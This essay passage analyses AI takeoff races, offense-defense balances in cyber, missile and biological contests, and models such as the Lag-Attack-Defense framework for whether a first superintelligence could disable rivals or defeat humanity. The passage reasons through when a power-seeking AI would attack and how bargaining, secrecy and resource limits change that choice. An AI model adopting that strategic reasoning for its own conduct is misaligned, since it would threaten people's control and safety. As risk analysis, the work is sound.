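Today's language models also provide a case for p below 1. According to scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the resources used to train it, each equal cut in error requires multiplying those resources. Algorithms have also improved at a fairly steady percentage rate even though the number of people and the amount of money in the field have grown enormously, so the returns to added effort look weak.

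Neither fact settles the matter. A small cut in a model's error rate at predicting text can greatly improve what it can do, so the scaling law may measure the wrong thing. Steady progress with growing effort is also compatible with a high r. If efficiency doubled every six months while the total research ever done doubled every year, progress would be steady and r would be 2. r would be below 1 only if total research doubled more often than efficiency.

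On this evidence, p could easily be above or below 1. Anyone confident that a lead would widen, or that it would close, is relying mostly on an untested judgment about experiments.

### How fast is fast enough?

Even a high p doesn't give a leader much if the rival is close behind and each round of improvement takes a long time. For a lead to run away, the leader's capability must double in much less time than the lag. If it doubles at a steady rate, then

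ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, and they suggest that full automation of AI research might cut this to a month or two. The table shows what that would do to two possible lags. (The ratios are an illustration and cover software only.)

| Doubling time | Lead with a seven-week lag | Lead with a four-month lag |
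|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| One month | 3 times | 16 times |
| One week | 128 times | About 170,000 times |

A lag that hardly matters today would leave a rival far behind if capability doubled every week. Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear reactor shows how much the length of a cycle can affect the speed of growth. In the Chicago pile, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and output doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same growth per generation, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

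Training runs slow AI self-improvement much as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. Developers typically need three to six months to train a successor to today's systems, so a leader with a four-month lead might be only one generation ahead. Early writers about self-improving AI often imagined a program that thought at something like the speed of a computer's processor and could rewrite itself in seconds or hours, but today's systems produce at most a few thousand words or word fragments a second. The size of each generation's improvement also matters, since one very large improvement could equal many small ones.

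Eth and Davidson think long training runs would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If software became 30 times more efficient, for example, a developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a stronger model. AI researchers could also make improvements that need little or no retraining, such as giving a model better tools and instructions or a short round of extra training.

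A delay can matter for a lead, though. Suppose the first run takes three months and every later run takes two-thirds as long as the one before. Even an endless series of runs would fit into nine months. But a leader with a seven-week head start would never be more than one generation ahead during the first five months, because its first two runs each last longer than seven weeks. After that, it could complete several generations before the rival completed one. Competitors or governments watching closely would have those five months to react.

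Power supplies and chip factories also take months or years to expand, so a leader that needs more hardware to keep improving would have to wait for that expansion once it had taken over all the existing machines it could.

### Who is ahead now?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, its Capabilities Index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on this index changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Since a rival must match the leader before passing it, this median is a rough upper limit on how long rivals took to match the best public model. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, trailed the best models by about four months.

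Developers use different methods and release models at different times, and the one with the latest release has often been ahead. This doesn't look like a runaway lead, or even like the growth equation, in which the rival always stays behind.

But how close rival systems are now is weak evidence of how close they would be later. In the p = 2 example, the leader is only 1.2 times as capable as its rival halfway to the explosion, almost exactly the ratio at the end of the p = 0.5 example. Someone who saw only those two ratios couldn't tell which lead was shrinking and which was about to widen sharply. Progress that kept speeding up would be a better early sign of a widening lead, particularly in a company where AI was taking over more of the research.

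In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, its family of AI models, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. This is the company's own measure, its own models made the ratings, and people still supervise the work. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These findings are consistent. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people spent the time saved on the other 74 percent, work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work, and in practice somewhat more, since it isn't instant and people have to check its output. If its share kept rising at the recent rate, this limit would soon offer little reassurance.

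Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, judged that the feedback loops in AI research had so far been too weak to produce runaway progress. Their judgment applies while people still lead most of the research, whereas Forethought's estimates are for when people no longer do any of it.

### What keeps rivals close

Laggards benefit from the leader's work. They can read its papers, train their models on its models' answers, or learn from a public release that something is possible. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length before answering worked very well, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model of similar ability four months later. Researchers also change jobs and take with them their knowledge of which ideas worked and which failed. Because most developers buy chips from the same few suppliers, a better chip usually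 helps several of them at once.

Copying can be added to the growth equation. Suppose a rival with capability B improves by its own efforts and also closes part of the gap to the leader:

dB/dt = B^p + c(A − B)

Here c is the speed of copying. In the p = 1 case, the leader starts 2.72 times as capable as the rival. If c is 0.5, the leader is 1.3 times as capable after two units of time and 1.1 times as capable after four. Any steady copying would eventually close the lead almost completely.

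If p is 2, copying helps much less. The rival gains ground only while its own capability is below c. Above that level the leader pulls away, because its self-improvement adds more than the rival can copy. So the habits that keep companies close today might stop working at about the time they mattered most. (This assumes that the speed of copying stays the same. More capable AI would probably make people faster at copying too, by helping them work out how a rival's model was built.)

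### What could let a leader escape

Secrecy lowers c. A developer that stopped publishing, guarded its models from theft and kept its staff would give rivals less to copy. Keeping a model inside the company would also help, because outsiders couldn't train on its answers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave safety reasons for holding back Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company could also hold back a model for competitive reasons.

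Internal use also makes public measurements of a lead less reliable. If a leader used a new model in its own research for three months before releasing it, and its rivals released theirs immediately, a public lag of seven weeks would mean a real lag of nearly five months. If everyone held models back equally long, the public lag would be about right. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening. This is one reason Eth and Davidson want AI companies to report their software progress to trusted third parties.

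How fast each side can improve depends partly on how much computing power it controls. In the growth equation, a rival that runs the whole process 10 percent faster makes up a lag of 1 by time 11, whether p is 0.5 or 1. In the p = 2 example, it would make up the lag of 0.1 by time 1.1, but the leader's explosion comes at time 1. More chips can therefore let a rival catch up when returns are modest, but when returns are high, the rival needs those chips early.

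Access to chips can also favor the leader. A company that earned more from a better model could buy more chips, and a government could help its own companies by restricting what foreign competitors can buy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead recommends spreading data centers and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties.

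A leader can't easily use all these advantages together, because a company that hides its best model from customers loses the income from selling it. It would need enough money from rich backers, a government or its older models to keep buying chips. The trade-off would weaken if the hidden model improved its successor so quickly that a few months of lost sales hardly mattered.

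## When attackers and defenders both become smarter, who gains?

The danger could grow even if companies, governments and the people who protect computer networks all get better AI at the same rate, because the same improvement may help an attacker more than a defender.

The traditional measure of the offense-defense balance is a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defenses worth $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out the hidden assumption that $6 million would then overcome $2 million. If that were always true, increasing both sides' spending by the same factor would never change which side prevails.

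### Ratios and differences

A contest success function is a formula that turns the efforts of two sides into each side's chance of winning. Economists use such formulas for many kinds of contest, from sports to war, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of them. In one, the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two efforts:

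p = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

In the other, it depends on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C₁ − C₂)))

C₁ and C₂ are the two sides' efforts, and m and k determine how much an advantage in effort matters. For illustration, the table uses m = 2 and k = 0.04, which give the stronger side the same chance under both formulas at the start.

| Efforts | Stronger side's chance, ratio formula | Stronger side's chance, difference formula |
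|---|---|---|
| 60 against 40 | 69% | 69% |
| 120 against 80 | 69% | 83% |
| 240 against 160 | 69% | 96% |

If both sides keep doubling their efforts, the odds stay the same under the ratio formula, but the stronger side becomes almost certain to win under the difference formula.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to fit fights on open ground between sides that have full information and never tire. He expected the difference formula to fit when there are places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. In those conditions, the loser usually keeps something. With the values in the table, a side that makes no effort against an opponent's effort of 40 still gets 17 percent under the difference formula, but nothing under the ratio formula. An AI that never tired and could watch everywhere would presumably make contests more like the ratio kind. The stronger side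 would then gain nothing from equal growth, but the loser could no longer keep something by hiding.

Peace is also easier under the difference formula. Under the ratio formula, if neither side arms, the tiniest effort raises one side's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent, so somebody is always tempted to arm. Under the difference formula, a tiny effort brings only a tiny gain, and both sides may decide it isn't worth making. Ewerhart and Sun's *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* extends this formula to many contestants who value the prize differently, and shows that at most one of them makes any effort when luck matters enough.

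Chess ratings follow the difference formula, so equal gains in points leave the odds unchanged. But if ratings of 1500 and 1400 both double, the stronger player's expected score rises from 64 to 76 percent. The ratio formula is the difference formula applied to the logarithm of effort. So to know whether the odds change when both sides become twice as smart, we need to know what doubled and how it affects the contest.

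### First the attacker gains, then the defender

Neither of Hirshleifer's formulas distinguishes an attacker from a defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe do, by writing the attacker's expected success as a function of what each side invests:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is whatever the attacker wants, such as territory or secrets. The question is how S changes as A and D grow together.

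Who gains might change as both sides become smarter, and a border wall illustrates why. A wall along half a border does little good because the attacker can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

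In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, an attacker can cross a border at several points. The defender doesn't know which ones the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker packs as many troops as will fit into a few of them. Troops behind cover have an advantage over advancing troops, so the attacker needs superior numbers wherever it attacks. They also assume that all the points are alike and that no reinforcements arrive. The table applies their formula with the values from their example: ten crossing points, room for one division per side at each, and two attackers lost for every defender.

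| Divisions on each side | Defenders at each point | Attacking divisions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With one division on each side, the attacker sends its whole force to a single point, loses a fifth of it to the few defenders there and gets the rest through. With five divisions on each side, the defender has half a division at every point, which is just enough to stop a full attacking division.

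Their software model gives a similar curve. The attacker is looking for zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users don't know about. If the program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, then the attacker can expect to hold

E[S] = A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. The model assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left, and that nobody adds new flaws during the search.

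Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it wherever a well-covered point is safe, one gap is enough to give the attacker something worth having, and defenders leave gaps at first but can eventually cover every point. They report that it still holds under several more realistic assumptions, such as reinforcements in the invasion model and diminishing returns to the search for flaws. It also appears in a far more detailed invasion model by the military analyst Stephen Biddle and colleagues.

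But the models are about quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast the invention of the dreadnought, a new kind of battleship, with the later race between Britain and Germany to build more of them. They think the effects of building more of something are easier to predict than the effects of inventing something new. A smarter AI can bring both kinds of change. It can search for known kinds of flaw much faster, which is like hiring more searchers, and it may also find kinds of flaw nobody had thought to look for.

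### Ten flaws

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability x, independently of each other. If the defender immediately repairs everything it finds, the attacker ends up with a usable flaw when it finds one that the defender missed. The chance of this is x(1 − x) for each flaw, so the chance that the attacker holds at least one is

1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10

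| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |

The table is symmetrical, so the attacker is as likely to get in when both sides find 95 percent of the flaws as when both find 5 percent. Defenders end up better off than they were at the start only once they find nearly all the flaws.

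Large programs are harder to defend. If a program has 1,000 flaws instead of ten and each side finds 99 percent of them, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one that the defender missed. Both sides have to find 99.99 percent before the attacker's chance falls back to 9 percent. New kinds of flaws also set defenders back. If both sides find 99 percent of the original ten, and smarter models then make it possible to find 90 flaws of an unfamiliar kind, of which each side finds 5 percent, the attacker's chance rises from 9 percent to 99 percent.

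Defenders benefit when both sides find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized search tools may find the same flaws more often than human experts, whose methods vary more. If both sides used identical tools and the defender always searched first, the attacker would have no flaws left to exploit at any value of x. So shared blind spots, which make AI models worse at checking one another's work, would also make them easier to defend against.

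A head start also helps the defender. If the attacker finds half the flaws and the defender finds 90 percent, the attacker's chance of success is 40 percent, compared with 94 percent when both find half. This is an argument for letting defenders use a powerful model before everyone else can, but it fails if the attacker is the model itself.

### Slow patches and new code

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the repair is installed on the machines that need it. Suppose defenders repair only a share s of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them. The chance that an attacker finds a given flaw and can still use it then becomes x(1 − sx).

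| Share repaired in time | Attacker's chance when x = 5% | When x = 50% | When x = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 94% | 9% |
| 95% | 39% | 95% | 46% |
| 80% | 39% | 97% | 90% |
| 50% | 39% | 99% | 99.9% |

Slow repair hardly matters at first, because defenders don't know about most of the flaws, but it becomes the most important factor once they know about nearly all of them. If defenders are too slow to repair at least half of the flaws they find, the defensive phase never begins, and every improvement in searching helps the attacker.

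AI could write and test repairs quickly, but hospitals and power companies may still need people to approve them and a period of low use to install them. A reader of a post by the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued that when defense includes a fixed delay, speeding up both sides helps the attacker. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, and a repair takes 5 days of technical work plus 5 days of waiting for approval. If AI makes the technical work on both sides ten times as fast, the attack takes 3 days and the repair takes 5.5, so the attack is now ready before the repair.

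The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but software companies add them all the time. Suppose each new release of a program contains two new flaws, both sides eventually find every flaw, and each side is equally likely to find any given one first. The attacker then finds at least one first in 75 percent of releases, however good the search tools are. But developers can search their code before they release it. If they catch 99 percent of the flaws then, and the attacker later finds 99 percent of the rest, the attacker gets a usable flaw in only about 2 percent of releases. Good AI therefore seems likely to favor defenders of new software who take the time to use it, but older programs that no one maintains are a bigger problem.

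AI also helps developers write more code, which then has to be searched for flaws. If the added code has as many flaws per line as the old, defenders have to find and fix flaws faster to keep the number remaining from growing.

### What the 2026 tests measure

AISI has the clearest evidence of progress on the attacker's side. One of its tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

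A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck. However, AISI found that the later version also completed a second test, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had passed that test before. GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded even on AISI's network with no deliberate way in.

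According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI considers its estimates consistent with those of METR, a nonprofit that tracks AI performance on programming tasks. METR found that this performance had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is roughly a sevenfold increase each year.

But these tests can't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining, because they only test attackers. AISI says its simulated networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the attacker's A has been rising while the defender's D has stayed close to zero, so the attacker does better. A capable AI guarding the network might make it much harder to break into, but these tests don't measure that.

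Defenders have used AI-like tools for years. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, programs found, repaired and exploited flaws without human help. Machines can therefore do the defender's work, but the same machines could also do the attacker's. The number of flaws AI has repaired doesn't show which side gains, because that also depends on how many flaws remain. After a thousand repairs, software that started with 1,010 flaws would have only 10 left, but software that started with 100,000 would still have 99,000.

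Many attackers also have to use weaker models than the best defenders can. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at hacking. At METR's doubling rate, such a model could complete tasks only about a fifth to two-fifths as long as the leading model could. AISI has since found a narrower gap, though it doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap were four months, as Epoch AI found for AI capabilities in general, attackers' models could complete tasks about half as long as the leading models could.

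### How to recognize the defensive phase

The security expert Bruce Schneier has suggested that defenders will eventually be able to find and repair every flaw in a given piece of software. The ten-flaw example offers a way to tell whether they are getting close. If the two sides search independently, the share of flaws found by attackers that defenders have also found estimates x. A share well above half would mean that further improvements in searching favor defense, as long as repairs are fast.

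Investigators could estimate this by checking how many of the flaws used in real attacks were already known to defenders. They would need to correct for the fact that attackers are less likely to use a flaw that defenders have repaired. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that defenders had found. The best study Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of, from the RAND Corporation in 2017, supported him but did not settle the question. If he was right, software was then well on the attacker's side of the curve, and better tools for everyone would have made things worse at first.

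Another sign would be a much stronger model finding almost nothing new in old code that an earlier model had already checked. When defense is improving most, however, people might see many newly discovered flaws. That would be good news if repairs kept up.

The most direct test would add a defender to AISI's simulated networks. Researchers could give both sides the same model, measure how often the attacker succeeds, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the attacker's success rate fell over successive generations, equal gains would be favoring defense, at least on that kind of network. The defender should have to follow realistic rules about approval and downtime, since otherwise the test would leave out the delays those rules cause.

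### Missiles, germs and arguments

*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1*, an essay about AI and biotechnology, argues that the most important misconception is that there is a single offense-defense balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions for a defensive phase seem to hold in some areas and fail in others.

Adding missiles and interceptors in equal proportion probably never comes to favor the defender. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting. On average, three missiles out of ten get through, or thirty out of a hundred, so the ship gets worse off as both sides grow. For further growth to favor the ship, it would have to surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Smarter guidance could help by raising each interceptor's chance of a hit. At 97 percent,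 only three missiles in a hundred would get through on average, although smarter guidance might also help the incoming missiles dodge.

Drones could be different, because defensive drones can coordinate with one another, hover around a target and stop several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm might therefore leave no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is plausible but far from certain.

Biological attack looks worse for defenders. A vaccine can protect against one disease, but defenders may have to prepare for many. One of Tabarrok's readers imagined hundreds of engineered viruses and argued that people would be unlikely to accept hundreds of vaccines, even if their immune systems could cope. Defenders would then need measures that work against many diseases at once, such as isolation or ultraviolet light that sterilizes indoor air, but the reader worried about the side effects of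 both. Even if AI designs a vaccine quickly, people still have to test and distribute it, while an attacker can skip the trials.

Full coverage is hard to define for persuasion, since nobody can patch a person against every misleading argument. The experiments in which AI out-argued experts had no rival AI on the other side, so they don't show who would gain if both sides used it. Another of Tabarrok's readers worried about groups that permanently lock in their own values, since they could use AI to change other people's minds without having to defend their own.

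### Does the balance ever change much?

Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that predictions of technology shifting the balance between attackers and defenders have a poor record. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the world. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable increase in biological attacks. The death rate from war shows almost no trend between 1400 and 2013, despite the change from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

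He tentatively suggests that this is because attackers are usually defenders too. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers, so a technology that favors attack or defense may not shift power much between people who do both.

Several readers replied that this doesn't cover the original case of a lone person who wants to destroy the world, because such a person has nothing to defend. Others brought up technologies that clearly favored one side, such as castles and then the cannons that defeated them. Nuclear weapons are also a reason not to read too much into a record of deaths, because no one has built the worst weapons physicists have thought of, so they don't appear in the data.

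A longer reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, argues that deaths in war are a bad measure of the balance. When defense is strong, wars may be less common but can last longer and kill more people, as in the First World War. Territory might be a better measure, and by that standard the strongest powers have gained a lot. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than any four groups did 100,000 years ago.

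The reply's best argument is that attackers may need only a temporary advantage. Stronger neighbors have destroyed or permanently subdued many societies, and any later return to balance between attack and defense came too late to help them. An AI also might not need to defend itself against its own weapons if they harmed living things but not machines. Tabarrok's explanation is weakest here because it depends on attackers and defenders having similar weaknesses.

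The reply's argument that the worst wars are getting deadlier is less convincing. Wars that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since. But a reader pointed out that this may be because more of the world now fights at the same time. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population where it took place, but it barely affects the worldwide death rate.

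Tabarrok's history suggests that any one new technology is less likely to upset the balance, and people who predicted such changes have often been wrong. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire had already shifted the advantage to defense. But his evidence is a weaker guide to contests in which one side is an AI, because it covers contests between humans, who react at about the same speed and die of the same things.

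### Why an even balance could be worst

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that the worst case for two rival states is that AI leaves attack and defense about equally strong.

In one model, each state decides how much to spend on weapons and whether to attack. If defense is much stronger, a small, inexpensive army is enough to deter an attack. As offense gets stronger, both sides need larger armies to keep the peace. An extra division matters most when neither attacking nor defending has a built-in advantage, so spending on a war peaks around that point. Once offense is far ahead, war becomes likely but short, and both sides spend less because who attacks matters more than who has the larger army.

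Bressler and colleagues model a war as a series of operations, each of which may end in a stalemate. Their formula implies an average of 1.1 operations per war when offense has a tenfold advantage, two when neither offense nor defense has an advantage, and 11 when defense has a tenfold advantage, though hardly anyone would start a war in that last case. The winner of a war also never has to arm against the loser again. They cite Japan, where siege cannons and professional armies helped three warlords end more than a century of civil war. About 250 years of peace followed.

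Bressler and colleagues conclude that states do best when defense is very strong, second best when offense is very strong, and worst in between. The middle is also where the attacker does best in the ten-flaw example, but for a different reason. In that example, the number of usable flaws rises and then falls as both sides become more skilled, whereas Bressler and colleagues compare technologies that favor one side or the other.

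The second-best case, a fast and decisive war, offers little comfort about superintelligence. It averages the outcomes for the winner and the loser, and the loser gets nothing. Such a war is an improvement only if the rest can live with the winner. Most Japanese people could live well under the shogun who conquered them, but there is no guarantee that people could live well under an AI that defeated them.

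Bressler and colleagues add an exception. If even the winner of a war would lose more than it gained, attacking is never worthwhile, however strong offense is. They think nuclear weapons may have put much of the world in this position, and that it could last even if AI-enabled weapons favored attackers, unless something like effective missile defense made nuclear weapons less useful. But this deterrence depends on the attacker caring about what a war would destroy. A government that started a nuclear war would lose its own cities, which a misaligned AI might not mind. The AI would still have reasons to avoid such a war for as long as it needed power plants, chip factories and people to run them.

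## Could the first superintelligence disable its rivals before they can defend themselves?

The offense-defense balance describes two sides that are both ready to fight, but the first superintelligence might attack before its rivals are ready. If it disables them during development, it doesn't matter how evenly matched the two sides would have been later.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have the clearest model of this situation, which they call the Lag-Attack-Defense model. It has two AI systems that both seek power and can plan ahead. The laggard starts some time after the leader. Each goes through an equally long takeoff, which ends when the system is acting on its own and can prepare an attack or a defense. The leader then prepares an attack and the laggard prepares a defense. The leader prevails if

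attack time < lag + defense time

The length of the takeoff doesn't appear in the formula because it delays both systems equally. If the lag is 20 days, the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defense takes 5, then the laggard's defense is ready five days before the attack, whether takeoff lasts a week or a decade. The formula still favors the leader, because a laggard that prepares its defense as fast as the leader prepares its attack starts later and always loses.

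The simplest version of the model makes eight assumptions:

- The leader can only attack or pursue its other goals, and the laggard can only defend itself or pursue its other goals.
- Each system attacks or defends as soon as it can.
- Each system knows which of them is ahead.
- There are only two systems.
- An attack always succeeds against a system with no finished defense, and always fails against a system that has one.
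- The two systems interact only once.
- Neither system knows what the other has decided to do.
- The systems can't avoid a conflict by bargaining.

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack or the defense would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model each duration as a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation (a measure of spread). They give two examples but don't specify the unit of time.

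| Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Chance that the leader prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (spread 3) | 6 (spread 1) | 3 (spread 1) | Almost 100% |
| 15 (spread 3) | 30 (spread 3) | 3 (spread 1) | About 0.3% |

In the second example, the laggard's defense is ready on average 18 time units after the leader's takeoff ends, and the attack doesn't come until 30 units after it ends.

These numbers are examples, not forecasts. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest a rougher method that requires only ranking the three times. The leader is certain to win if the attack takes less time than the defense, or less time than the lag. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months and the attack and defense to take days, and so gives the leader at least a 92 percent chance of winning.

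They argue provisionally that both conditions are fairly likely. They expect attacks to be quicker than defenses mainly because attackers have an early advantage in hacking, which they acknowledge may not last. They circulated the draft for comments, and no published version seems to exist.

### When both sides get faster

If greater intelligence speeds up attack and defense by the same factor, the result depends on what happens to the lag. The table illustrates this by applying a speed-up to the second example, in which the leader almost never won.

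| Speed-up | Attack time | Lag plus defense time, if the lag stays at 15 | Leader's chance, if the lag stays at 15 | Leader's chance, if the lag shrinks equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 18 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 times | 20 | 17 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 1.8 times | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 2 times | 15 | 16.5 | 67% | 0.3% |
| 3 times | 10 | 16 | 97% | 0.3% |

The laggard was safe because a defense took 27 units less time than an attack, and it started only 15 units late. A speed-up of 1.8 times cuts that 27-unit advantage to 15, which only matches the lag, and any further speed-up gives the leader the better odds. Equal gains in intelligence can therefore turn a nearly certain balance into a nearly certain victory for the leader, even though they help attack and defense equally. If the lag shrinks in the same proportion, the same events happen faster.

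For the laggard to keep even odds after a tenfold speed-up, the lag would have to fall from 15 to 2.7. This could happen if the lag is mostly research time and AI speeds up the research. It is less likely if the laggard is waiting for chips, a power supply or government permission.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the same effect in reverse when they suggest limiting AI systems' access to resources. In their example, the attack takes 100 units of time, the defense takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader finishes one unit before the laggard is ready. If scarce resources make the attack and the defense each take 50 percent longer, the attack takes 150 units and the defense takes 75. With the same lag, the laggard is ready after 126 units, before the attack is complete.

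Thinking faster may not speed up every part of an attack. Suppose 20 of the 30 units in the second example are spent building machines, which no amount of intelligence can speed up. The attack then takes at least 20 units, while the laggard is ready, on average, by 18 at the latest, so even an infinitely fast thinker would usually fail. The limits on intelligence discussed earlier therefore protect rivals from an attack that needs factories, but much less from one that needs only software.

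The model also starts the laggard's defense only after the laggard takes off, although its developers could find and repair its weaknesses before then. With the threefold speed-up, the attack comes at time 10 and the laggard is ready at time 16, so being ready more than six units earlier would usually save it. This would be difficult because people or weaker AI systems would have to build a defense that holds against a superintelligence.

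### Would the leader choose to attack?

In a more realistic version of the model, the leader weighs what it could gain against what it could lose. If p is its chance of success, it attacks when

p × value of winning + (1 − p) × value of failing > value of not attacking

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and leaving the rival alone is worth 10. If a failed attack is worth 0, the leader attacks whenever its chance of success is above 10 percent. If failure is worth −200, the chance must be above 70 percent. A leader that is 92 percent sure of success would hold back only if failure were worse than about −1,000, so deterring a confident attacker takes a very large penalty.

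Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a successful attack to be worth far more to the leading system than leaving its rival alone, because a surviving rival could interfere with the leader's plans or overtake it and attack. If the attack fails, the leader could lose trade with its rival or face retaliation. The rival should almost always defend itself, even with a small chance of success, because a failed defense leaves it no worse off than not defending itself at all.

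They think changing what AI systems value may be more practical than changing attack or defense times. For example, developers could build systems that care much more about the near future than the distant one, so that permanent control would be worth little extra to them. If success were worth 100 and leaving the rival alone were worth 90 instead of 10, the leader would need a 90 percent chance of success to justify attacking, even if failure were worth 0. But developers who could reliably set a system's values this way would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

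Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also let each system choose between attacking, defending and pursuing other goals, but this changes little. The laggard could win by attacking only if its attack time plus the lag were shorter than the leader's defense time, and the leader might attack while the laggard was preparing.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes a bigger difference. With the threefold speed-up, a system that knows it is leading has a 97 percent chance of success if it attacks. A system that is behind attacks at 25, when its rival has had plenty of time to prepare a defense or attack first. A system that thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind therefore has only about a 48 percent chance of success. A defense is also worth more to it, because it may be the one under attack. Secrecy helps a leader pull away, but it can also discourage attacks, because no system can be sure it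 is the leader if every developer hides its best system.

Having more than two systems favors defense for similar reasons. The leader has to defeat every rival and may have to divide its resources among the attacks, and each rival might also attack it. Suppose that in the first example the leader faces many rivals, all with a lag of 60, and attacks them one at a time. It can disable ten by time 60, but the eleventh attack would finish at 66, and the remaining rivals would have their defenses ready at 63.

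This protection is weaker if the rivals share vulnerabilities, because one attack might work on all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making AI systems more varied, though they admit this could make it harder to align them all by the same method. They also warn that more projects would make it harder for people to detect and disable a dangerous system, or to agree not to build one.

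### Could they make a deal?

Fighting harms both sides, so two rational opponents can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why AI systems might fight anyway. Each might exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and neither could trust the other to keep its word. For example, if the laggard gave up some of its computing power in exchange for peace, the leader would still gain by attacking, and the attack would now be easier.

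In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein discusses the same problems in a possible conflict between AI systems and people. He thinks they are especially likely in that case because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't easily see how an AI reasons, and the two sides may interpret the same information differently. AI systems might understand one another better than people understand them, which would give them a better chance of reaching a deal with each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a leader with a lot to gain from trade might keep a bargain, which would make it more likely that several systems survive.

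If systems do bargain, hiding information from them could backfire. Uncertainty discourages attacks in the model because the model rules out bargaining. But when a deal is possible, two sides that misjudge each other's strength may both refuse terms they should have accepted.

### A takeover that takes years

An AI might need years to gather enough money, knowledge and equipment to take over. The blogger titotal, who ran the chess experiments described earlier, argues that such an AI couldn't simply wait until it was strong enough, because rivals would keep appearing in the meantime. If every AI wants complete control for its own purposes, each threatens the others' survival. Even an updated version of the same system is a rival if the update has changed its goal.

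In titotal's simple model, an AI has to defeat humanity and then beat the other AIs, so its overall chance of success is

chance of defeating humanity / number of competing AIs

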